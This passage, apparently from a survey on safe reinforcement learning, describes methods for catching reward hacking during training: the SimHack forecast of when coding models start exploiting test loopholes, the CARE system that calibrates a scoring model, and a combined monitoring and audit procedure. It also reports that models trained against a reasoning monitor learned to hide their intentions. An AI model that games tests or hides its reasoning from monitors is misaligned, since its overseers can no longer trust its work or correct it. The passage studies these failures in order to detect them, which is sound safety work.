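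Feldman and colleagues used the method to predict from camera images when a quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also made another quadcopter controller switch to a backup mode when its planned path entered the suspected unsafe region. They reported safer behaviour in 30 test flights across six tasks.

The guarantee requires future unsafe states to be exchangeable with the flagged ones, which in practice means the same policy, starting conditions and human standard for what counts as unsafe. Each reinforcement learning update changes the policy, so the guarantee no longer holds after the first update. The method is better suited to a frozen policy, for example when a robot collects real-world data between rounds of training.

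*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of a scoring model that changes. Its system, CARE, passes uncertain cases to people and learns from their answers. Each update can invalidate the earlier calibration, and so can selecting cases for labelling because they are uncertain. CARE therefore recalibrates continually, weighting past labels by their relevance. On four datasets it needed 25% to 81% fewer human judgements than other methods. But it assumes that annotators are always right. It also assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution, so it allows for retraining the safety model but not for changes in the policy.

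### Predicting exploits before training

In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva describe a method for predicting, before a run begins, when exploits will take over. They trained language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the model write the tests for its own code. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

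For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an answer will be correct, an exploit or something else, without simulating the language model itself. It draws answers from these probabilities, then changes the probabilities for all problems according to which answers earned high rewards. It uses a few completed runs to estimate the size of these changes. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset times.

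The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. One plan had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the onset and were all assigned the same final step. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, about half that of the estimate from real runs.

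A higher rate of exploits before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Sampling more answers per problem led to an earlier onset, as did starting with easy problems. Four problem orders that the researchers chose with SimHack delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run took about 49, so the method saves computation when a developer compares three or more plans.

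SimHack requires a reliable detector of exploits, past runs on the same set of problems, and a loophole that already appeared in those runs. The experiments used automatic code tests as the reward, so they don't show whether the method works with a learned reward model. A developer could still use its predictions to schedule audits. Deng and colleagues also predict the step by which 20% of runs will have reached the onset, and several audits should take place well before then. A first warning at the onset would come far too late, because half the answers are already exploits by that point.

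### A combined procedure

These checks detect different failures, so it makes sense to run the ones that need few resources continuously and use human labels to confirm their alarms. The table gives one way to combine them. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and the developer would have to set the limits from earlier runs.

| Check | How often | When to retrain the scoring model | When to stop training the policy |
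|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Every batch | An alarm, if audit labels confirm a rise in error | The absolute ceiling is exceeded |
| Score level and dispersion | Every batch | Many scores above the labelled range, if people disagree with them | Nearly all scores suddenly reach the maximum |
| KL since the last relabelling | Every batch | An audit at half the budget shows more error | The budget runs out before an audit has passed |
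| Second reward model, on a sample | Every batch | The gap exceeds its limit, if audit labels confirm it | The second score falls while the first rises |
| Representation outliers and common phrases | Every few batches | Annotators find that the new behaviour scores too high | The new behaviour is dangerous |
| Random audit | Fixed intervals | The error rate exceeds its limit | People prefer an earlier snapshot |
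| Targeted audit | Fixed intervals and after alarms | Annotators find a new kind of mistake | A severe harm received a safe score |

Human confirmation limits unnecessary retraining. If each of the first five checks causes one false alarm per 500 batches, together they cause about five. Sending 300 replies to annotators after each false alarm would take 1,500 labels, whereas five full rounds of 500 would take 2,500. Confirming the alarms first also avoids five rounds of retraining.

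When an alarm meant to stop training goes off, the developer should pause without waiting for confirmation, because a pause is easy to reverse and a policy can learn an exploit within a few dozen steps. During the pause, people read the highest-scoring responses and a random sample, and compare the current policy with the last snapshot that passed an audit. If quality has fallen, the developer goes back to that snapshot or to the starting policy, and retrains the scoring model before continuing. If people find nothing wrong, the developer resumes training and records the event as a false alarm, so they can adjust the limit later.

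None of these signals should become part of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments in which researchers trained coding models against a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions from the monitor and kept exploiting the task. Repeatedly choosing training settings because they produce few alarms has a similar, weaker effect. A developer should therefore use at least one source of evidence, such as a random audit by people who supplied none of the training labels, only to decide whether to continue training.
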